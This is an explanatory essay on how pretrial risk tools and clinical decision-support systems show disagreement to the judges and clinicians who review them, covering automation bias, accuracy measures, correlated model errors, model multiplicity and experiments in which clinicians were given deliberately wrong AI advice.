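# How decision-support tools should present disagreement to the judges and clinicians who review them

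## The tools, their reviewers and the kinds of disagreement

A decision-support tool is software that gives a professional a score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. American courts use such tools when judges decide whether to hold a defendant before trial, and some use them at sentencing. Hospitals use them to warn of dangerous doses, find disease on scans and suggest diagnoses. The reviewer is the judge or clinician who sees the output and may follow it or depart from it. A departure is called an override.

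In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) use "disagreement" for any case in which the system's output differs from the course the clinician prefers. They add that the word does not imply that the software has agency.

### A detention hearing and a sepsis alert

In August 2017 a New Jersey judge had to decide whether to jail Jonathan Mercedes until trial. Mercedes faced charges over a road-rage shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin that police had found in a car he was driving. Pretrial staff had run the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score, once for each set of charges. In the drug case he scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of missing court and 6 out of 6 for the risk of new crime. Both reports recommended against release, but the judge ordered his release with monitoring. The judge noticed that the drug score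 counted the shooting as a charge pending at the time of the drug offense, although police had not yet arrested Mercedes for it. Without that item, the recommendation would have been to release him.

In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the judge on that point. A wrong arrest date on a complaint form may have caused the error the judge corrected. But the court faulted much of the remaining reasoning for the override: the judge had treated two drug convictions as one, had apparently given little weight to nine missed court dates, and had discounted the evidence because of doubts about an informant's reliability, a question that belonged to a later stage. It sent the case back for a new decision.

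The clinical case comes from Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know how the fluids would have affected her.

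*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts, offers a notation that helps to sort out such cases. The tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. The human prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for informative things missing from the data and ε for noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanor that reveals little. Mercedes's pending charge was an error in X. Hart's catheter, which played no visible part in the alert, may belong to U, often called private information, as may the way a patient walks or answers questions. A tired judge who takes a dislike to a defendant is acting on ε. The tool and the human may also weigh the same facts differently, since f and g are different functions. All of these produce the same visible result, a decision that departs from the tool's output,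 but only some are good reasons to depart.

### What reviewers see

The PSA report is unusually open. The tool makes three predictions, each from a different combination of nine factors, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the project that supports the tool.

| Factor | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | Yes | Only if 20 or younger with a current violent offense |
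| Current violent offense | | | Yes |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Either kind of conviction | Yes | Either kind of conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | Either kind of conviction | Yes | Either kind of conviction |
| Prior violent conviction | | Yes | Yes |
| Missed court date, past two years | Yes | Yes | |
| Missed court date, older | Yes | | |
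| Prior sentence to incarceration | | Yes | |

Each factor earns points. The totals for missing court and new arrest convert to scales from 1 to 6, and the total for violent arrest converts to a flag that is present or absent. The points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and to have been rounded to whole numbers. A pending charge counts toward all three outputs, which is why one wrong entry mattered so much to Mercedes. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) oblige courts to print all nine results and the three scores on every report and forbid merging the scores into one. A judge can therefore find a bad input and work out its effect, if there is time. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) reports that an initial release decision usually takes a few minutes.

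Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix for turning scores into recommended release conditions, and New Jersey's framework recommended against release for certain charges whatever the score. Hassan Travis had the lowest possible score on both scales, but the recommendation was against release because he was charged with first-degree robbery. The defendant in Justia's *New Jersey v. S.N* (2018) had the same scores and recommendation. The trial judge gave the recommendation great weight and ordered detention, which two higher courts found to be an abuse of discretion. In its joint ruling on the Travis and Mercedes appeals, the state's Supreme Court held that a recommendation based on the charge alone cannot justify detention, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. New Jersey judges must still explain any departure from the recommendation. A judge who released someone like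 Travis would override the recommendation while agreeing entirely with the prediction, and a report that showed only the recommendation would hide that agreement.

COMPAS is a commercial tool whose scores reach some judges in sentencing reports. Its maker, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it, which suggest that it uses something close to a simple weighted sum of a person's characteristics. But a judge who suspects that one input is wrong has no published formula for calculating how much the score would change. Wisconsin's highest court allowed such scores at sentencing, with written warnings, in the 2016 Loomis case.

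Medication alerts interrupt a clinician who is already doing something else. In 2013 staff at a UCSF hospital in San Francisco gave a teenager, Pablo Garcia, 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one, according to the university's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). The Hospitalist reports that the software flagged the dose at every step and that each time a person kept it, essentially because everyone trusted the electronic record. The number of alerts may also have played a part. In The Digital Doctor's *The Doctor*, a chapter on the same case, the resident found alerts a constant nuisance, and even routine Tylenol for a feverish child set one off. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, did think 39 pills was a lot. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she scanned the barcode on the first pill, the scan confirmed the incorrect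 number, and she gave him all of them.

Image classifiers mark a suspicious area on a mammogram or a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, and the clinician looks again at that spot. With a language model, a physician describes a patient and gets back a list of possible diagnoses, with reasons written in prose. The wording may sound sure or hesitant without being based on any measured probability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) contrasts these systems, which supply an interpretation, with older instruments such as laboratory analyzers, which supply a value for the clinician to interpret.

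### Five things a tool might disclose

A tool can disclose its own uncertainty, usually as a probability. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, a primer for judges and lawyers, Desmarais and Lowder (2019) explain that a 20% likelihood of missing court means that 20% of people with that score missed court in the population on which the developers built the tool. The rate may differ in another county, so a percentage alone conveys uncertainty about what the defendant will do but not about the percentage itself. In their view, deciding whether 20% is low or high is a matter of policy, not science.

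Model disagreement means that two or more models give different answers to the same question about the same case. For example, the PSA might rate a defendant as likely to miss court while a second pretrial tool places that risk at the bottom of its scale. Differences among the PSA's three scores do not count, because the scores predict different outcomes, and a defendant can be likely to miss court but unlikely to face a new arrest.

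Software that learns from expert opinion may hide disagreement between experts by returning a single answer where they gave several. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old with a history of bleeding and a small clot in the lung. The software recommends full-dose blood thinners, but the physician prefers close monitoring. Research on such small clots is mixed and guidelines leave the choice open, so a second physician might agree with either.

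Contrary evidence consists of facts of the case, or findings in the literature, that count against the recommendation. The catheter was one such fact. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes another. A cancer nurse in Sacramento was sure that a sepsis alert had failed to account for her patient's leukemia, but hospital rules required a physician's approval to override it. An alert could show such a fact beside the flag if the record contains it.

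Finally, a tool can show reviewers that its answer differs from theirs, but only after they have recorded their own. For example, a radiologist might record a scan as normal and then see a message that the software found an abnormality. A PSA report cannot include such a message if staff complete it before the judge has reached a view.

A single figure on a screen, such as "70%", would not show which kind of disagreement it measured. It could mean that seven in ten past patients with these findings had the disease, that seven of ten models returned the diagnosis, or that seven of ten specialists did. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. Another test may resolve doubt about the patient. It may not resolve a split among specialists over the small clot, because they can agree on every fact and still differ on how much bleeding to risk, and there the patient's own wishes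 matter more than another scan. Pozzi and colleagues point out that in the invented case the software's recommendation and the physician's are both cautious, one about the clot and the other about the bleed. No confidence figure would show that. A contrary fact needs checking, as the arrest date did. A conflict with the reviewer's own conclusion is a reason to go back over the reasoning, and it has no natural percentage.

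Models that learned from the same records can agree and all be wrong. A clinician and a tool can also agree on a wrong answer, a situation for which Pozzi and colleagues borrow the name "false confirmation". A display that appears only when the two differ will stay blank in that case. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can fit every disagreement. That seems right, though their argument rests on a hypothetical patient, and designers cannot use it to determine which displays busy people will read correctly.

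### Automation bias, reliance and override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A commission error is following wrong advice despite contrary information, as Levitt did with the barcode. An omission error is failing to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when a radiologist misses a tumor that the software didn't mark. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply both when the software's suggestion was wrong and when it missed a cancer, but rates this evidence as weak because the studies were small or not randomized.

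The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s. In flight simulators, they and their colleagues watched pilots miss faults that the automation had not reported and act on a false engine-fire warning that other instruments contradicted. Medical researchers began studying automation bias as hospitals computerized, and by 2014 Kate Goddard and colleagues were measuring it in general practitioners' prescribing decisions.

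Over-reliance is accepting a tool's wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting its correct advice, as the San Francisco staff did with the dose warnings. Appropriate reliance is avoiding both. These terms describe results, whereas automation bias describes a habit of mind, so one can occur without the other. For example, a physician who follows a tool that is right 95 times in 100, and who sees no sign that its advice is wrong in the other five cases, over-relies five times without any bias.

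The word "override" does not imply that the decision was right or wrong. In pretrial work, it also has a second meaning, which can cause confusion. Desmarais and Lowder describe tools that let the staff member who completes the assessment raise or lower the estimate before the judge sees it. That adjustment is part of the tool's output and is separate from a judge's later decision to depart from it.

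### How accurate criminal risk tools are

Whether an override is likely to help depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who missed court than to a randomly chosen one who did not, counting ties as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

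Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools put about two pairs in three in the right order. Another review, of nine sentencing tools, found values from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. Among studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Clinical software can be no better. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in hospital use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it.

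Readers of these figures describe them very differently. The 2021 review calls the pretrial results "good to excellent". The Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that once supported the tools, dismissed them in 2020 as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin answer that the tools should be compared with unaided human judgment, which does worse in decades of research, rather than with perfection. That is a fair reply to the call to abolish the tools, but it helps a judge deciding a single case less, because a tool that misorders a third of pairs is informative and still often wrong.

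The AUC also doesn't reflect how common the outcome is. Typically no more than 1% to 3% of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime. If 20 of 1,000 people released will be rearrested for one, a tool with an AUC of about 0.72 might flag 10 of them, along with a fifth of the other 980, or 196 people. About 5% of the 206 people flagged would then be rearrested for a violent crime. That is more than double the average rate of 2%, but a judge would be unlikely to guess from the words "violence flag" that it is only one person in twenty.

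To state such a figure accurately, a tool must be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to offend. A tool can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated, because doubling every probability leaves the order, and hence the AUC, unchanged. (Sánchez uses "calibrated reliance" in a different sense, to describe a clinician who forms a view before consulting the system and checks any disagreement.) Very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. For most of these tools, a court that wanted to print a probability beside the score would have little published evidence that the probability was accurate.

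## What theory says disagreement should do to a decision

### When an override helps

Even a perfectly calibrated probability is an average over everyone who shares the same recorded facts. In the notation of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the tool predicts from those facts, X, while the reviewer's prediction also reflects private information, U, and noise, ε. Suppose a tool puts a defendant's risk of missing court at 20%, and the judge orders supervision for anyone above 30%. At the hearing the judge learns a fact that the record omits and that is three times as common among people who miss court as among people who appear. A risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Tripling the odds gives 3 to 4, or a risk of about 43%, so the judge should order supervision despite the tool's lower estimate. If the fact had been equally common in both groups, the risk would have stayed at 20% and an override would have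 added only noise. If the score already includes a pending charge, raising the risk because of that charge counts it twice, even if the charge does predict missed court dates.

Real adjustments mix information and noise. In a simple model, the true risk is the tool's figure plus u, the correction that the judge's private information justifies, but the judge's actual correction is u + e, where e is unrelated error. If u and e both average zero, the average squared error is the variance of u for a judge who follows the tool and the variance of e for a judge who adjusts. Adjusting therefore helps only if e varies less than u, so a judge with real insight into defendants can still do worse than the tool by being inconsistent.

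It is unclear how much private information judges use. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites work by Dhami and Ayton in which simple rules using a few cues reproduced British bail decisions. A two-factor rule best fit about three-quarters of the participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in data from two courts, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Judges who decide this way have little chance of improving on a tool through U. The paper still argues for discretion where the algorithm lacks highly relevant information, including morally relevant information.

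Researchers cannot easily tell from court records which overrides rest on information. If a judge detains someone whom the tool rated low risk, nobody sees whether that person would have returned to court. This is called the selective labels problem. Researchers cannot solve it by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them on the basis of U. The decision may not reveal the judge's risk estimate either, since a judge can accept the tool's prediction and detain for another reason. Studies that work around these obstacles suggest that some judges' overrides do better than the tool and others' do worse.

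### Two tools and one defendant

A second tool adds information, and Bayes's rule shows how much it should change the estimate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants will miss court, and a tool rates 70% of them as high risk (its sensitivity) and 70% of the others as low risk (its specificity). It will rate 140 of the 200 as high risk, but also 240 of the other 800. Since 140 of these 380 people will miss court, one "high" result raises the estimated risk from 20% to about 37%.

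If a second, equally accurate tool rates the same 380 people and its errors are independent of the first tool's, it rates 98 of the 140 and 72 of the 240 as high. The risk for people with two "high" results is 98 in 170, or about 58%. The other 42 and 168 people get a "low" result, so their risk is 42 in 210, or 20%, the same as before either tool rated them. But if the second tool copies the first, all 380 get another "high" result and their risk is still 37%.

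Most pairs of tools probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the second tool repeats the first tool's result for a random half of the defendants and gives an independent result for the rest.

| Second tool's relation to the first | Risk if it also returns "high" | Risk if it returns "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 58% | 20% |
| Copies half the time | 43% | 20% |
| Always copies | 37% | Never happens |

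Copying makes agreement less informative. In this example a conflict still cancels the first result, because the second tool can contradict the first only when it is not copying. The number of people with conflicting results falls from 210 of the 380 to 105.

A count of agreeing models is therefore hard to interpret. When five such tools all return "high", the risk is about 95% if their errors are independent and 37% if four of them copy the fifth. The risk is also 37% when the tools are independent and three return "high" and two return "low", because each "low" cancels a "high". A reader who sees "3 of 5 models" on a display could easily take the risk to be 60%.

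The same reasoning applies to a reviewer and a tool. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The physician and the tool each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If the physician's suspicion and the tool's flag come from the same X-ray, the second flag adds much less. The mistake of treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

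Amin and colleagues measure the overlap as the share of the tool's cues that the reviewer already has. In their model, the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information minus the loss from misusing it. A perfect reasoner never loses by seeing advice. A reviewer who ignores the overlap gains from advice when the overlap is low. At intermediate levels, a weak tool makes this reviewer's decisions worse and a strong one improves them. When the overlap is high, either the reviewer or the tool alone would do better than the reviewer with advice. This supports listing the tool's inputs, as the PSA report does, so that reviewers can check which of their own reasons the score already includes.

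The model also implies that if tools keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the tools should eventually decide alone. That conclusion depends on judging decisions only by prediction error. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* notes that people may prefer human decisions because they consider them more legitimate, a concern that greater accuracy does not address.

When measured, models' errors are often far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. A hospital that buys a more accurate model for a second opinion may therefore get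 a less independent opinion.

People and models share errors too. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5 models with human forecasters. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on one set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these figures to 0.50 and −0.34. It was the only prompt that made a correlation negative. Reviewers seldom know exactly how good a tool is, but Byun and Wilder prove that they can still be sure of gaining from one that is at least somewhat informative, provided that its errors are not positively correlated with their own. If they are, the guarantee requires a better tool, a less accurate reviewer or both. The data come from forecasting, and the correlations for sepsis alerts or court scores could be quite different.

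### Equally accurate models, different answers

Developers usually pick one model from many that perform about equally well but give the same person different answers, a situation called model multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates it with 100 people in four groups of 25, one for each combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions. Four scoring rules each misclassify a different group. All four are 75% accurate, yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and everyone's result depends on which rule the developer picked.

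They then used records from ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS to build their own simple models for predicting rearrest, separate from Equivant's formula. The best model was wrong about a third of the time. For 44% of people, at least one model within a percentage point of its accuracy gave a conflicting prediction, and switching to a single one of these rivals could change 17% of predictions. A less thorough search, through 1,100 standard models, produced figures of only 10% and 7%, so an audit may find little multiplicity because its search was not thorough enough. For violent rearrest, the prediction depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

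The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) examined what happens when developers retrain a model on different samples of the same data. It used random forests, which combine many decision trees. For about 20% of the COMPAS predictions, two forests trained on different samples were as likely to disagree as to agree.

Other data show less disagreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied prison releases in Catalonia, where the RisCanvi tool has been in use since 2009. They built 78 models with similar accuracy but quite different weights. Two models chosen at random agreed about 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people near the cut-off between the two predictions. The models also had to meet certain conditions, such as never raising a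 person's score for progress in rehabilitation. These conditions may have narrowed the range of predictions.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found that competing models' risk estimates can vary substantially. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) warns that two clinical models with the same AUC may give a patient materially different risks, and so lead to different treatment. Showing a judge or clinician a single score would hide that difference. If models split mainly near the cut-off, however, a warning that they disagree would add little to a score just above it.

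Marx and colleagues want developers to report multiplicity the way they report error rates, so that the people affected can contest the choice of model. Disclosure may also lead an agency to give those people the favorable prediction, or to abandon the tool.

Averaging the models or letting them vote makes the output more stable. But *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that an answer that wins with 51 votes might have lost if the developers had trained 103 models. Its remedy is to abstain unless enough models agree. This makes the remaining answers more consistent by construction, though not necessarily more accurate, and the reviewer gets no advice in the contested cases. None of these methods removes errors that the models share. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), groups of X-ray models consistently misclassified some images, and because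 the models agreed, no measure of disagreement would have flagged those images.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) objects that multiplicity comes from restricting developers to one type of model, and that two conflicting models can be used to correct each other. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) explains the correction procedure that Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein devised. The procedure finds a group of people on whom the models differ, compares the predictions with what happened to that group, and corrects a model that is wrong on average. It repeats this until the models no longer differ much, and each correction can only improve accuracy. This is a good way to resolve disagreement where outcomes are available, but a court lacks them for the people it detained.

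Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with their basic scoring model, this cut the false positive rate from 43% to about 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. The argument depends on the score leading to punishment. A sepsis alert that always used the lowest estimate would miss more patients who need treatment.

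### Measuring appropriate reliance

A theory of advice also needs a way to tell good use from bad. Trust is a poor measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with advice. A nurse may distrust an alert and still follow it because the protocol says so. Two measures of appropriate reliance use the reviewer's answers before and after seeing the advice:

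- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the reviewer was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the reviewer switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the reviewer was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the reviewer kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the tool scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. Suppose a group of physicians is initially wrong in 60 cases where the advice is right, and switches to the advice in 45 of them. The group is initially right in another 20 cases where the advice is wrong, and keeps its answer in 8 of them. It scores 75% on relative AI reliance and 40% on relative self-reliance. The advice has corrected 45 answers and spoiled 12, so accuracy has risen, but a study that reported only accuracy would not show that the physicians followed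 most of the wrong advice.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found a similar loss in data from an earlier pretrial experiment with lay participants. In 36% of cases, a participant's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, but 32% of those predictions got worse after the participant saw the algorithm's.

Neither measure covers cases where the reviewer and the tool start with the same wrong answer, so false confirmation does not affect the scores. Both also require a known right answer, and there is none for the hypothetical patient with the small clot.

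### Whether disagreement is worth keeping

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer and the tool are estimating the same thing. Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinical disagreements are of different kinds. The physician may have information the tool lacks. Both may have the same evidence but give it different weight, for example by treating an old bleed as more or less serious. Or the conflict may be about values, which Bayes's rule cannot settle.

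They use this to criticize three general policies. One is deference, which Bjerring and Busch defend by arguing that physicians have a duty to form accurate beliefs and so must agree with a superior system. Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims of superiority are often exaggerated and that deference undervalues trained intuition. When a tool does prove more accurate, that weakens the objection about exaggeration but not their point about values.

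Another policy lets the human overrule the tool. Guidelines and the EU's AI Act require this option but don't specify when people should use it. A third policy, from Kempt and Nagel, requires a second physician's opinion for any conflict over a diagnosis. A patient with a clot may not have time for that, and the second opinion may only add a third view. A second physician who reads the same scan may also repeat the first one's error, much as the copying tool did. The rule doesn't apply when the physician and the tool agree.

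Pozzi and colleagues conclude that disagreement can be valuable in itself. It can prompt a physician to repeat a test, look for more evidence or consider a treatment that neither side had proposed. For the small clot, the physician might choose a short course of blood thinners.

This compromise is not necessarily good just because the software prompted it. If the clot is harmless, the short course adds a risk of bleeding without any benefit, and if the clot is dangerous, the course may be too short. The advice should influence the physician only to the extent that it adds new information, such as the outcomes of many similar patients. Reconsidering is also risky, because the physician may change a correct decision.

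Designers cannot tell from this theory how reviewers will behave. Correlation neglect, in which reviewers double-count shared evidence, is one assumption about them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) makes another, that a judge may fear the repercussions of releasing someone whom the tool recommended jailing, and so may follow the tool despite private information that the risk is low. A note about shared evidence might help a reviewer who double-counts it, but would not help a judge who fears blame.

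Useful information in the advice also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that compared unassisted people, algorithms alone and people assisted by an algorithm. Assisted people did best in only 16 of them. In the paper's own online hiring experiment, however, assisted participants did better than both unassisted people and the best algorithm. Their advice came from an algorithm designed on the assumption that it would change their decisions only where they were unsure.

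## Experiments on clinicians given wrong advice

Over-reliance on a decision-support tool is hard to study on a hospital ward. If the tool is wrong about one patient in fifty, errors accumulate slowly, and the correct diagnosis may not be known for months. Most researchers therefore use scans or written cases with known diagnoses and insert the wrong advice themselves. Clinicians see a suggestion with each case and give a diagnosis, usually without knowing that some suggestions are deliberately wrong. The researchers then compare accuracy with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice.

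The harm from wrong advice is the drop in clinicians' accuracy compared with having no advice. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice is usually larger, because it also includes the benefit of right advice and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases. Some of the most quoted figures compare only right and wrong advice, with no unaided readings.

### Mammograms and hospital vignettes

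In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides the patient's next steps. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

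*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. There were only five very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the field. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Because nobody read the images without suggestions, it is unclear how much of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers came from bad advice lowering their accuracy and how much came from good advice raising it.

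Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly. These were omission errors, and the missing prompt seems to have changed where people looked as well as what they concluded. The researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many software errors.

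Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied systematic errors in AI predictions. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

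The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With heatmaps, the gain was 4.4 points and the loss was 9.1. The heatmaps could have revealed the bias, since they highlighted irrelevant features such as the low bone density of older patients. But they reduced the loss by only about 2.3 points, and the confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

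AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Those participants had little reason to use the heatmap as a check. Three cases were also too few for anyone to notice that age kept affecting the model's output.

### Physicians with AI training

Training is an obvious remedy for that kind of ignorance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to ordinary reference sources and to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o,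 which they were free to ignore. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from, judging the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14.0 points. Accuracy on the leading diagnosis alone was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

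These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice the overall loss, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the physicians who didn't consult it, the average loss among those who did was even larger.

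GPT-4o's age matters little here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The lack of two comparison groups is a bigger limitation. The trial included no untrained physicians, so, as Sánchez points out, it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect. It also had no group that worked unaided, so it cannot show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than having no ChatGPT. It does show that trained physicians with a free choice can still be misled. The same team has since tested warning cues.

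A course on language models may also be too narrow. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI, so part of the problem is how people use any advice when they are unsure.

### Eardrums, autism records and X-rays

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 259 Swedish general practitioners, trainees and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums for 30 seconds each. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and acute infection. They then saw the same images in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI system but that one of the researchers had made up. The correct diagnosis had the highest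 probability for 18 images, and a wrong one did for the other three.

With advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. It rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 images with right advice and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. A study that compared only right and wrong advice would have reported a gap of 58 points (83% against 25%). But 26 of those points were there before anyone saw advice, because the three images were harder. The right advice added another 16, and the wrong advice caused only the remaining 16. The gap in the mammography study may have a similar mixture of causes.

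The study also recorded what happened to each first answer:

| First answer | AI's suggestion | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 3,132 | 91% |
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 46% |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 51% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 455 | 10% |

Right advice corrected participants' wrong answers 51% of the time (relative AI reliance), while wrong advice overturned their right answers 54% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 46%). As a group, participants showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. Some of the changes had nothing to do with the advice, since participants also dropped 9% of the right answers that the AI had confirmed. The study had no group that looked at the images twice without advice, so it cannot separate this inconsistency from the effect of the advice.

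In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that shows clinicians the evidence behind its suggestion. It underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the criteria met and suggests a decision. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two of them with the tool. They were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their confidence was about as high when the tool was wrong as when it was right.

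When the tool was wrong, participants who had not finished their medical training got none of their four decisions right, while those who had finished got four of six right. The difference is large but rests on only ten decisions. In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool suggested otherwise, and four of the six people who saw its suggestion gave the wrong answer. Three of the six who worked without the tool also got it wrong, so some participants may have missed the sentence or discounted it for reasons unrelated to the tool.

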